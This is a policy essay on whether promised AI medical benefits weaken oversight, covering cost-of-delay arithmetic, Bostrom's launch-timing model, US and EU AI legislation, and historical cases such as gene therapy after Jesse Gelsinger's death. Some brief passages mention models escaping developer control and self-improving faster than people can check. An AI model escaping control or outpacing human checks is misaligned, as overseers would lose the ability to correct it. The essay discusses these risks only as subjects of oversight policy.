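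The existing regulator also affected what a promise could change. The FDA could relax its standard of proof one drug at a time, without a vote in Congress on each decision. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA gave Congress a reason to think a new law unnecessary. Britain's voluntary authority might have had the same effect, but Parliament had already come close to a ban, so British scientists had good reason to want a law that protected their work as well as restricting it. By contrast, American scientists were in little danger of a national ban by late 1977, and Kennedy's bill would mostly have subjected them to inspections and penalties.

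Three cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, especially since the cases also differed in country and decade. But they suggest checking two things when someone uses a promised cure to argue about a safety rule, including one for AI. The first is whether the people who would benefit are the same people who would bear the risk, and the second is whether the researchers have anything to fear if no law passes.

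## Do promised benefits weaken the oversight of frontier AI?

Since 2024, officials who blocked, narrowed or postponed AI rules have mostly said they were protecting economic growth or staying ahead of China, and have seldom mentioned cures. But promised benefits can reduce scrutiny in less obvious ways. Campaigners can argue that a safety rule kills patients by delaying a treatment, or that different laws in every state will prevent the benefits. Ministers can tell a safety body to help the industry grow, and investors can pay to defeat politicians who want rules.

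### How many lives does a delay cost?

In 1977, critics of the recombinant DNA bills warned that regulation would delay insulin. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, made the much broader claim in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI would cause deaths. He called these preventable deaths "a form of murder".

This cost-of-delay argument is easier to judge in numbers. Suppose a cure would save D lives a year and a safety rule delays it by T years. The delay costs D × T lives. Suppose the same rule lowers the probability of human extinction by r. If N people are alive, the rule saves r × N lives on average. It saves as many lives as it costs when

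r = (D × T) / N

Cancer kills about 9.7 million people a year, and about 8.2 billion people are alive. If a rule delays a complete cure by one year, r is 9.7 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.12 percentage points. The rule would therefore break even if it cut the risk of extinction from 5 per cent to 4.88 per cent.

| What the rule delays | Lives lost to the delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
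|---|---|---|
| A complete cancer cure, by one year | 9.7 million | 0.12 percentage points |
| A complete cancer cure, by 90 days | 2.4 million | 0.03 points |
| A cancer cure with a 50 per cent chance of arriving, by three months | 1.2 million | 0.015 points |
| An end to all deaths, by one year | 62 million | 0.76 points |

The last row uses the figure of 170,000 deaths a day from Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

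These thresholds are low compared with many AI researchers' estimates of the risk. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent. If that estimate is right, a rule that delays a cancer cure by a year needs to remove only about a fortieth of the risk to be worthwhile.

But nobody knows how to measure whether a rule does that. A duty to report accidents might lower the risk by far more than 0.12 points, or not at all. A badly designed national rule could even raise it by letting a less careful country take the lead. The formula can't settle how a legislator should vote, but it shows how little safety a rule must provide to justify a given delay.

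Counting lives rather than years of life also overstates the benefit of the cure, because cancer mostly kills older people. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at about 40 years. If a cured cancer patient gained 15 years, the threshold in the first row would fall from 0.12 points to about 0.04. It would fall much further if we also counted the people who would never be born after an extinction.

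### What the argument takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the cure will arrive, but a developer's promise may not come true. The lives lost to a delay therefore have to be multiplied by the chance of a cure. The third row of the table uses a 50 per cent chance, which is generous for a complete cure.

It also assumes that the rule delays the cure. Many AI safety rules would not delay a model, because they only require a company to publish a safety plan or report accidents. Even a rule that held back a model for a year might delay treatments by much less. Drugs spend about ten years in trials and review, and researchers could keep working with existing models in the meantime. A delay would matter most if the new model were the only way to find the right drug target.

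Finally, the argument holds only if medical research needs the models the rule covers. California's main AI safety law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, far more than specialised tools such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold needed. The leading AI-designed drugs also came from specialised software. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

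This last assumption is becoming more reasonable as general models improve. Drug makers already use Claude, for example. An exemption for medicine would be hard to write for such a model, because the knowledge that helps it design drugs could also help it design poisons.

### Bostrom's case for launching soon

Bostrom, an early proponent of the extinction argument, has written the most developed version of the cost-of-delay argument. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing is also dangerous, because the disease will eventually kill the patient.

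His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

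(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

That number depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy by only 20 years, to 60, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. Bostrom cites Amodei's 2024 essay, among other works, for the claim that AI could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so the philosophical argument rests partly on a company leader's forecast.

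An average can also obscure how risky a choice is. At a 96 per cent risk of death, launching still gives an average of 56 years, but only because of a 4 per cent chance of living for 1,400. Most people would refuse that bet. Bostrom recognises the problem, and his later models give less weight to each extra year of a very long life.

His more realistic models calculate when to launch, assuming that safety research gradually lowers the risk. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year and miss a successful launch. The best delay is usually under ten years, and it is longest when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress.

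The result depends on how the model treats death. Bostrom gives everyone a constant yearly risk of dying before the launch. To match an average of 40 remaining years, that risk must be 2.5 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, waiting a year is then worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by at least about 2 percentage points. But 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people is a rate of only about 0.76 per cent, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, a reduction of roughly half a point would be enough. Considerably fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than the 2.5 per cent risk implies.

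Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are alive now. He notes that his 2003 work reached a very different conclusion about future generations, for whom even a very long delay could be best if it made extinction less likely. One objection to the surgery comparison is that a heart patient consents to the operation, while a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

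Even so, the paper leaves room for some oversight. Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A government would probably need legal powers to enforce such a pause.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 in September 2024 is the decision that comes closest to using the cost-of-delay argument. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom warned that the bill might curtail innovation "that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", but he did not name a disease or treatment. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

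That objection is hard to reconcile with any worry about cures, because much of the AI used in drug research is small and specialised, and the bill would not have regulated it.

Other opponents, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the bill would "kill California tech", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. The clearest appeal to medicine came from a supporter of the bill, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office published after the veto, Hinton said he was still passionate about AI's potential to save lives, but wanted a law "with real teeth".

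Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. These positions are some evidence about whether their warnings were sincere. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but OpenAI opposed a weaker requirement the following year, saying Congress should make the rules instead of the states.

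Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require outside audits. It also includes plans for a public computing cluster for researchers, so it combines state support with oversight. Some of the industry's largest companies still spent millions of dollars on a late campaign against it, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

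The title of the official announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), mentions the AI industry but not safety. Both bills open with findings that list advances in medicine among AI's possible benefits. These findings are weak evidence of motive, but they show that legislators saw no contradiction between expecting medical progress and regulating the companies that promise it.

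New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. She presented the result as a common standard for the two states. Industry pressure and the wish for uniform rules explain the changes better than promises that AI will cure diseases.

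### The appeal to one national rule

Companies that operate in every state stand to gain from pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have halted enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision.

Supporters tried again that September at a House hearing on the "Californication" of AI rules. Representative Darrell Issa, who chaired the hearing, said America could not build the next generation of AI under a patchwork of conflicting laws. Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025) reports that Republicans also feared losing the country's lead to adversaries such as China.

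Benefits to the public usually came last or in general terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the hearing that a mistake could harm geopolitical competitiveness, national security, economic growth, small businesses and "human flourishing", in that order. Liz O'Bagy, writing for the technology trade group TechNet, named investment, small businesses and global competitors. By contrast, *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late*, from an advocacy group, lists the creation of medicines first among the things AI is changing and predicts "unprecedented benefits".

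President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and signed an order aimed at state AI laws the next month (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An order cannot repeal a state law, so full pre-emption still requires an act of Congress.

Whether federal pre-emption reduces scrutiny depends on which state laws it removes and what replaces them. The benefits argument is incomplete, because a strict national rule would end the patchwork of state laws just as well as a lenient one. Someone who opposes both state laws and a strict federal law must therefore have a reason other than the patchwork.

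### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and both renamed them in 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than safety. He listed innovation, jobs, national security and health care among the fields AI would transform.

Three days later Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the change would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The institute would focus on threats such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Its remit narrowed, but it kept testing advanced models, which was its most important work.

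The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre still tests models for dangerous abilities through voluntary agreements with developers. But it must now also resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and may find it harder to criticise the companies it defends.

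The promised benefits that mattered here were growth and innovation rather than cures. The new emphasis on security also gave both bodies a purpose that governments sceptical of "AI safety" would fund. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman, has since worked to secure more money for the American centre, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026).

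### Money in elections

Leading the Future, a political spending group, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It says it opposes policies that stifle innovation, help China gain superiority in AI or "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world". The promised benefits are therefore one of its three stated reasons for fighting regulation.

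The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Yet some of its ads attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works with US immigration enforcement. If the group's strategists had thought the promise of cures would win votes, they would probably have used it more. Their choice is consistent with the experiments in which optimistic messages about AI had little effect on the demand for rules.

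Such spending could weaken oversight even if it changes no voter's mind, because politicians may avoid sponsoring AI bills for fear of becoming the next target. That effect is hard to observe. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

### Europe's postponement

Hopes of growth can lead governments to loosen AI rules they have already passed, as in the European Union. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or judging loan applications, were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The new dates are December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

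The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and that simpler rules would cut costs and help European businesses compete. The missing standards were a real problem, since a company cannot easily comply with a duty that nobody has spelled out. But the Commission could have kept the original dates and been lenient at first, so the decision to delay also reflected how much it valued growth.

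The postponement barely affected frontier AI. Duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the makers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks. Europe delayed rules on particular uses of AI, including some medical ones, but kept its rules on the models that developers say will produce cures.

### More promises and more proposals for rules in 2026

Promises of cures do not seem to reliably weaken oversight. In 2026, proposals for federal oversight of AI multiplied, although the Genesis Mission expanded and Amodei made his boldest medical promise that November. By September, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

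| Proposal | Main powers and duties | Benefits or dangers its backers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Published safety plans, audits and fines; three-year override of some state laws | Innovation, leadership, security, workers |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments | Innovation, leadership, catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft, September | Duty to design against catastrophe; power to block unsafe models; override of state laws | Biological and nuclear threats |
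| Amodei's outline, November | Testing, evaluators inside companies, power to block risky training, waits between models | Medicine, science, less poverty; serious risks from AI |

The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. It would apply its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

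For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws about their use. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard into a maximum. He has a point, because states could not respond to new dangers from model development while the override lasted. But the draft would also require outside audits nationwide, which California's SB 53 does not require.

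None of the six representatives who released the draft mentioned cures in their statements. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan used AI's promise as a reason to have rules, writing that AI holds extraordinary promise, "but the promise alone is not a strategy".

In July they and others turned the draft's safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. Obernolte again spoke of innovation and American leadership.

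The Senate draft would go further. It would let the government stop the release of certain models, and companies could challenge the decision in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating the draft with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

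However, proposals provide no oversight until they are adopted. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An opinion article in Fortune (2026) warned that the dispute over pre-emption could block bills that both parties otherwise supported. Trump's June order asked developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review, but allowed them to decline.

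Events in 2026 are evidence against the simple theory that promised benefits make legislators lose interest in safety. But the fact that promises and regulatory proposals grew at the same time does not show that promises cause regulation. More capable models could explain both trends, because they make both the hopes and the fears more believable.

### When the people making promises ask for rules

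Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is the strictest in the table and the only one that begins with medicine. He recalls that he started out as a biologist looking for treatments and turned to AI because he thought it would find them faster. He then calls for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check it.

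He uses the same benefits to argue against stopping altogether. He writes that a pause would be undesirable, partly because AI will do so much good and partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The promise of cures can therefore be used to argue for a slower pace but against a halt. By the earlier formula, even if a 90-day wait delayed a certain and complete cancer cure by the full 90 days, it would break even if it cut extinction risk by 0.03 percentage points. Several such waits would add up, but each would need to reduce the risk only slightly to be worthwhile.

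Altman and Musk responded favourably to the first version of Amodei's plan in September. The November version had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The term means an industry shaping rules to suit itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

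Critics who want more regulation also worry that a leading company might welcome a rule that kept every company in its current position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

The effect would depend on the details. A wait that applied only to the most capable models would hold back the leader first and give its rivals time to catch up. A revenue threshold like the one in the June draft would exempt small companies, which weakens the usual charge of regulatory capture. But a large company can afford inspectors more easily than one just above the threshold, and can use the inspectors' approval to win customers.

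A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, is better evidence for the critics. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, and the bill would override some state laws.

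Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made a dangerous model even harder to stop. Requiring an imminent risk is a serious weakness, because officials may have to act before they can show that harm is close. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to revise it.

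Amodei asks for more in his November outline than was in the leaked draft. He may have planned this all along, since his first essay on pacing appeared a month before the leak, or he may have been responding to criticism. The revised bill will be a better guide to what Anthropic wants than either essay, especially if it gives the government power to act before a danger is imminent.

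## What happened to safety commitments when earlier promises faded?

A promise about a technology can lapse in four ways: the benefit misses its date, supporters quietly replace the promise with another, harm discredits it, or funders withdraw. Safety commitments differ in who can cancel them. A company or a scientist can drop a pledge without asking anyone. A funder can cut the share of a budget reserved for safety, and even an unchanged share provides less money when the whole budget falls. A funding condition binds everyone who takes the money, but the agency that wrote it can usually rewrite it. A statute lasts until a legislature repeals it, although officials may stop enforcing it.

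A fading promise could weaken or strengthen these commitments. Funding and attention may decline together, so that nobody pays for safety work or checks that it happens. Or sceptics may gain influence and demand stricter rules. Gene therapy is the most informative case because it first disappointed people, then killed a volunteer and later began to work, all under the same oversight committee.

### Gene therapy disappoints

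Gene therapy treats disease by delivering DNA to a patient's cells, usually inside a disabled virus. By June 1995, five years after the first treatment at the NIH, 597 people had taken part in gene transfer experiments. Harold Varmus, the NIH director, asked a panel to judge the agency's spending on gene therapy, about $200 million a year. In *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, Orkin and Motulsky (1995) found that no trial had definitively shown a benefit to patients. They blamed scientists and their sponsors for "overselling" results, and advised the NIH to fund more basic research and stop expanding special programmes for gene therapy.

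In the same period, the NIH was reducing its safety review. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which dated from the Asilomar era, had examined every gene therapy trial at institutions that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research, and no such trial could start without approval. In 1995 the NIH exempted trials that raised no new issues, because the feared dangers had not appeared and the FDA was reviewing the same trials. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) recounts that the NIH proposed abolishing the committee in 1996. Public resistance saved it, but in 1997 it lost its power to approve trials, so researchers could enrol volunteers before the committee had discussed the experiment.

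The NIH's stated reasons for this loosening concerned only the level of risk and the duplication of work, and there is no sign that the disappointing results caused it. Those results were a reason for more care, since a volunteer has less to gain from a risky treatment that probably does not work.

According to Strickland, Varmus told gene therapists in about June 1999, three months before Jesse Gelsinger died, that they had returned to basic research and become more restrained in what they said about their data.

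### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia properly. Diet and drugs largely controlled it. He volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that tested only whether the treatment was safe, so he could not expect to benefit. On 13 September 1999, doctors infused a high dose of the modified virus into the artery supplying his liver. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

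Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes the serious failures that investigators found. Gelsinger's liver was not working well enough that day for him to qualify for the trial. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver damage that should have paused the trial, but the researchers had not told the FDA immediately. They also had not told volunteers that monkeys had died after much higher doses. James Wilson, who directed the institute running the trial, and his immediate family owned 30 per cent of a company that gave the institute more than $4 million a year.

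The committee had approved this trial in December 1995, by 12 votes to 1 with four abstentions, so its loss of power may not be to blame for what went wrong. Some members had worried about infusing the virus straight into the liver, and the researchers agreed to put it into the bloodstream instead. The FDA later asked them to go back to the original method, and nobody told the committee. A stronger committee might have learned of the change and objected, although the FDA reasoned that the virus would reach the liver either way.

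The death also exposed a much wider failure to report harm. The NIH required researchers it funded to report every serious adverse event immediately, whatever its cause. When it asked for data from other trials using the same type of virus, it learned of 691 such events. Researchers had reported only 39 of them promptly, and officials told a Senate hearing they had "no explanation", according to California Healthline's *Gene Therapy*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Twenty Years Later, What Have We Learned from Jesse Gelsinger's Death?* says the figures became public through a *Washington Post* information request. California Healthline's *Human Trials* reports that the NIH later raised the total to 970.

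Patterson (2000), who ran the NIH office in charge, told senators that most of these events came from the patients' existing illnesses, other drugs or known side effects such as fever. The figures therefore do not mean that gene therapy had harmed hundreds of people. But researchers cannot be sure which events matter until someone compares them across trials, which was the purpose of the rule.

The same researchers had mostly obeyed the FDA. Raub (2000), a health department official, testified that they had reported adverse events to it properly and on time. The FDA's rules had the force of law, and the agency could stop a trial. The NIH could only withdraw funding, though potentially from a whole institution. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA required urgent reports for fewer kinds of event and kept those reports confidential, which made compliance easier. Even so, the comparison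 is unusually direct evidence that researchers take a legal duty more seriously than a funding condition.

Officials disagreed about whether the committee's loss of its power to approve trials in 1997 had made the under-reporting worse. Patterson pointed out that the duty to report had never depended on that power. In NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), a working group thought the loss had probably led researchers to think the committee's advice was unimportant. Both could be right, but the loss cannot fully explain the under-reporting, since Distillations dates the unreported events to the seven years before Gelsinger's death in 1999.

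### Tighter rules, then a recovery

In January 2000 the FDA stopped all trials at Wilson's institute. That March, the government began requiring sponsors of gene therapy trials to submit safety monitoring plans in advance. Later that year the NIH moved the committee's public review ahead of local approval, so that researchers would have its advice before enrolling volunteers. The health department opened an office to protect research subjects, and in 2004 the NIH and FDA launched a public database of gene therapy trials. The University of Pennsylvania and a hospital involved in the trial each paid just over half a million dollars to settle civil charges, without accepting the allegations. Wilson agreed not to sponsor FDA-regulated trials until 2010.

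The response had limits. BIO (2000), the biotechnology industry's trade group, reported that the committee rejected a temporary moratorium on trials using viruses after BIO and patient groups urged it to do so. The committee also did not regain the power to approve trials. President Clinton's administration wanted the FDA to be able to fine institutions up to $1 million for repeated violations, but Congress only held hearings, according to the Institute of Medicine. Agencies therefore did most of the tightening, and they could later reverse it. Obasogie (2009) argued in *Ten Years Later* that protections for trial volunteers were already waning.

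The science recovered slowly. In 2000 the NIH praised a treatment that appeared to cure children born without a working immune system. In 2002 one of the treated children developed leukaemia, and another did the following year, according to The Scientist's *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)*. Scientific American's *Tribulations of a Trial* reports that Wilson's laboratory meanwhile looked for safer viruses, found 120 and shared them with 700 researchers. Wilson later helped develop treatments for spinal muscular atrophy and an inherited form of blindness, according to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*.

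As gene therapy began to work, the NIH wound down its special oversight. The Institute of Medicine had concluded in 2014 that experience had eased many of the original concerns, and in 2016 the NIH limited its review committee to exceptional cases. The committee then reviewed only 3 of 275 proposed trials, according to RAPS (2018), a society for regulatory professionals. This suggests the committee had little left to do, but the narrower rule also reduced the number of reviews.

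In April 2019 the NIH stopped requiring researchers to submit gene therapy trials and report adverse events to it. It also renamed the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) and gave it the broader job of advising on emerging biotechnologies (NIH, 2019). Young reports that the agency also closed the database it had created after Gelsinger's death. Wilson had welcomed the plan in "The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done" (discussed in Medical Xpress, *Is the end of the recombinant DNA Advisory Committee a good thing?*, 2018). Opponents replied in *Protect NIH's DNA Advisory Committee* (2018) that scientists have to earn public trust through openness. The FDA and local boards still review every trial, but in private, so the change ended the only regular public review.

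### Nanotechnology's safety money

Officials changed what they said nanotechnology was for, though nobody ever declared that it had failed. In 2000 President Clinton talked about super-strong materials and finding tiny tumours. In December 2024 the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (2024) emphasised microchips, clean energy and climate change. Sixteen months later, under a different president, the council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) put AI and quantum computing first and added American "energy dominance".

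At first, funding for safety research held up better than funding for the programme as a whole. Spending on environmental, health and safety research rose from about $38 million in 2006 to about $90 million in 2010, or from roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the total. When total spending then fell by about a fifth, safety spending stayed at about $90 million or a little more, so its share grew to about 6 per cent. This was probably partly because safety research had started late and was still catching up with products already on sale.

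Research on nanotechnology's social effects did worse. In 2005 the National Science Foundation funded two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. It renewed them once, and the funding ended around 2016, in line with the foundation's usual limit of about ten years for such centres. But it did not replace them with centres of similar size, even though the wider initiative was still receiving about $1.5 billion a year. Some work on ethics continued within a network of shared laboratories.

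Safety funding since then is much harder to track. Safety research had its own budget category in the 2018 request, as JD Supra's *NNI Publishes Supplement to President's 2018 Budget Request* shows, but officials now report it under the broader heading of "responsible development". Totals for this category cannot fairly be compared with the old safety figures. The broader heading also means that a funder can cut safety research without anyone noticing.

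The whole programme may be shrinking again. President Biden requested a record $2.2 billion for 2025, and President Trump requested $1.45 billion for 2026, about a third less, though Congress decides the actual spending. The 2003 Act still requires the government to publish a yearly report breaking down spending by category, including responsible development. One small sign that social research has lost ground is that the 2024 report's list of abbreviations includes ELSI and the 2026 list does not. The 2026 list still includes the abbreviation for environmental, health and safety research.

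### What survived the fuel cell hype

A fuel cell makes electricity from hydrogen or another fuel without burning it. Around 2001, many people expected homes and cars to run on fuel cells. The German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published 120 articles about them that year, compared with 170 about the death of Princess Diana in 1997. The innovation researchers Ruef and Markard studied fuel cells for buildings to learn what happens after such a peak.

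Press attention to fuel cells collapsed and people lowered their expectations of the technology, but research and development continued largely as before. Ruef and Markard say this was because people still believed in the broad goals that fuel cells served, such as cleaner energy, and because the field by then had regular conferences and public programmes, which continued without the excitement. In 2003, two years after the peak, a European growth initiative earmarked €2.8 billion for hydrogen and fuel cells over the following decade.

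Bakker and Budde found more damage in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, which describes a hydrogen community that struggled to raise money after the hype, especially from private investors, and felt it was suffering for its earlier promises. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) helps reconcile the two accounts. It found that disappointment did the most harm where people had not turned their high hopes into stable institutions and long-term commitments.

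These studies all measured innovation, not safety rules, so applying their findings to safety is an inference. If the same pattern holds, a safety programme with permanent staff and a multi-year budget should survive disappointment better than a promise to do safety work later. But institutions can also protect a technology from the consequences of its failures, since the arrangements that kept fuel cell research going did not depend on whether it had delivered what was promised.

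A promise can also fade in some places before others. In *Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations*, Konrad and Alvial Palavicino (2016) describe the hype around graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, as a wave that moved between science, policy and markets. They also argue that governments help shape expectations through forecasts and roadmaps, and are then guided by those expectations. A ministry may therefore still be writing rules based on a promise that scientists have begun to doubt.

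### AI's earlier collapses

AI research has lost funding before. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review by the mathematician James Lighthill, who concluded that the field had not had the major impact its researchers had promised. British support then shrank to a few universities. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency also cut AI grants in the mid-1970s, including money for research on computers that could understand speech.

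Hopes for AI revived in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. In 1987 the market collapsed for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs, and the Defense Department's research agency soon cut its AI spending again.

These episodes offer little evidence about safety commitments because there were hardly any. The programmes do not seem to have reserved money for studying harm or required researchers to test for it. Some computer scientists objected to military uses of AI, but their funders had not promised to do anything about them. The systems were also too limited for most people to see them as dangerous.

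It is less clear than it seems that earlier promises faded. In *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence*, Galanos argues from historical documents and 25 interviews with British specialists that hype tends to move from one social group to another, sometimes under a new name, instead of fading. On that view, a loss of funding shows that one set of backers has given up, but others may be about to take up the promise.

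### How far a pattern holds

In gene therapy, oversight became stricter in response to harm, not disappointment, and only when the harm was visible and people could trace it to the treatment. In June 1999, three months before Gelsinger's death, another gene therapy trial stopped after three of its first six participants died. They had terminal cancer, and the NIH did not hear about the deaths until after Gelsinger's. Gelsinger had been fairly well, so his death was much harder to attribute to his illness.

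The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is a partial exception, because Congress responded more to the weak evidence for it than to its side effects. The drug's high price probably contributed to that response.

Laws have outlasted the promises that produced them. The 2003 nanotechnology Act is still in force, and so is the commitment to fund research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genomics, which began as James Watson's improvised pledge. In 1993 Congress required the NIH's genome programme to spend at least 5 per cent of its research budget on this work, and that requirement survived the missed forecasts of 2010 and 2020. A fixed percentage protects such research from being cut first, but its budget still falls when the programme's does. In nanotechnology, a share with no legal minimum even rose for a while.

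Standing bodies also last, though some lose their powers or are eventually closed. The gene therapy committee lasted more than twenty years after the disappointment of 1995, but it lost its main power within two years. Britain created a regulator for xenotransplantation in 1997 and kept it after Novartis stopped funding Imutran in 2000. The government closed the regulator in 2006, when little xenotransplantation work remained for it to oversee.

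These few cases are mostly American and mostly from medicine, and they differ from one another in many ways. Historians are also more likely to study commitments that left behind a law, a budget line or an office. Quietly dropped pledges leave few records, so these cases offer almost no evidence about how long a purely voluntary commitment lasts. Watson's pledge is the best documented, and it survived after Congress made it compulsory.

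## What has happened to AI developers' safety commitments?

Most AI safety commitments began as voluntary pledges, and earlier technologies left less evidence about these than about any other kind of commitment. OpenAI apparently did not give safety research the computing power it had promised. Companies have kept their pledges to governments unevenly, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Hopes and funding for AI were growing throughout this period.

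### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company said it had no solution. Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's pledge to give the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means processing power, mostly time on specialised chips, and AI researchers can do little without it.

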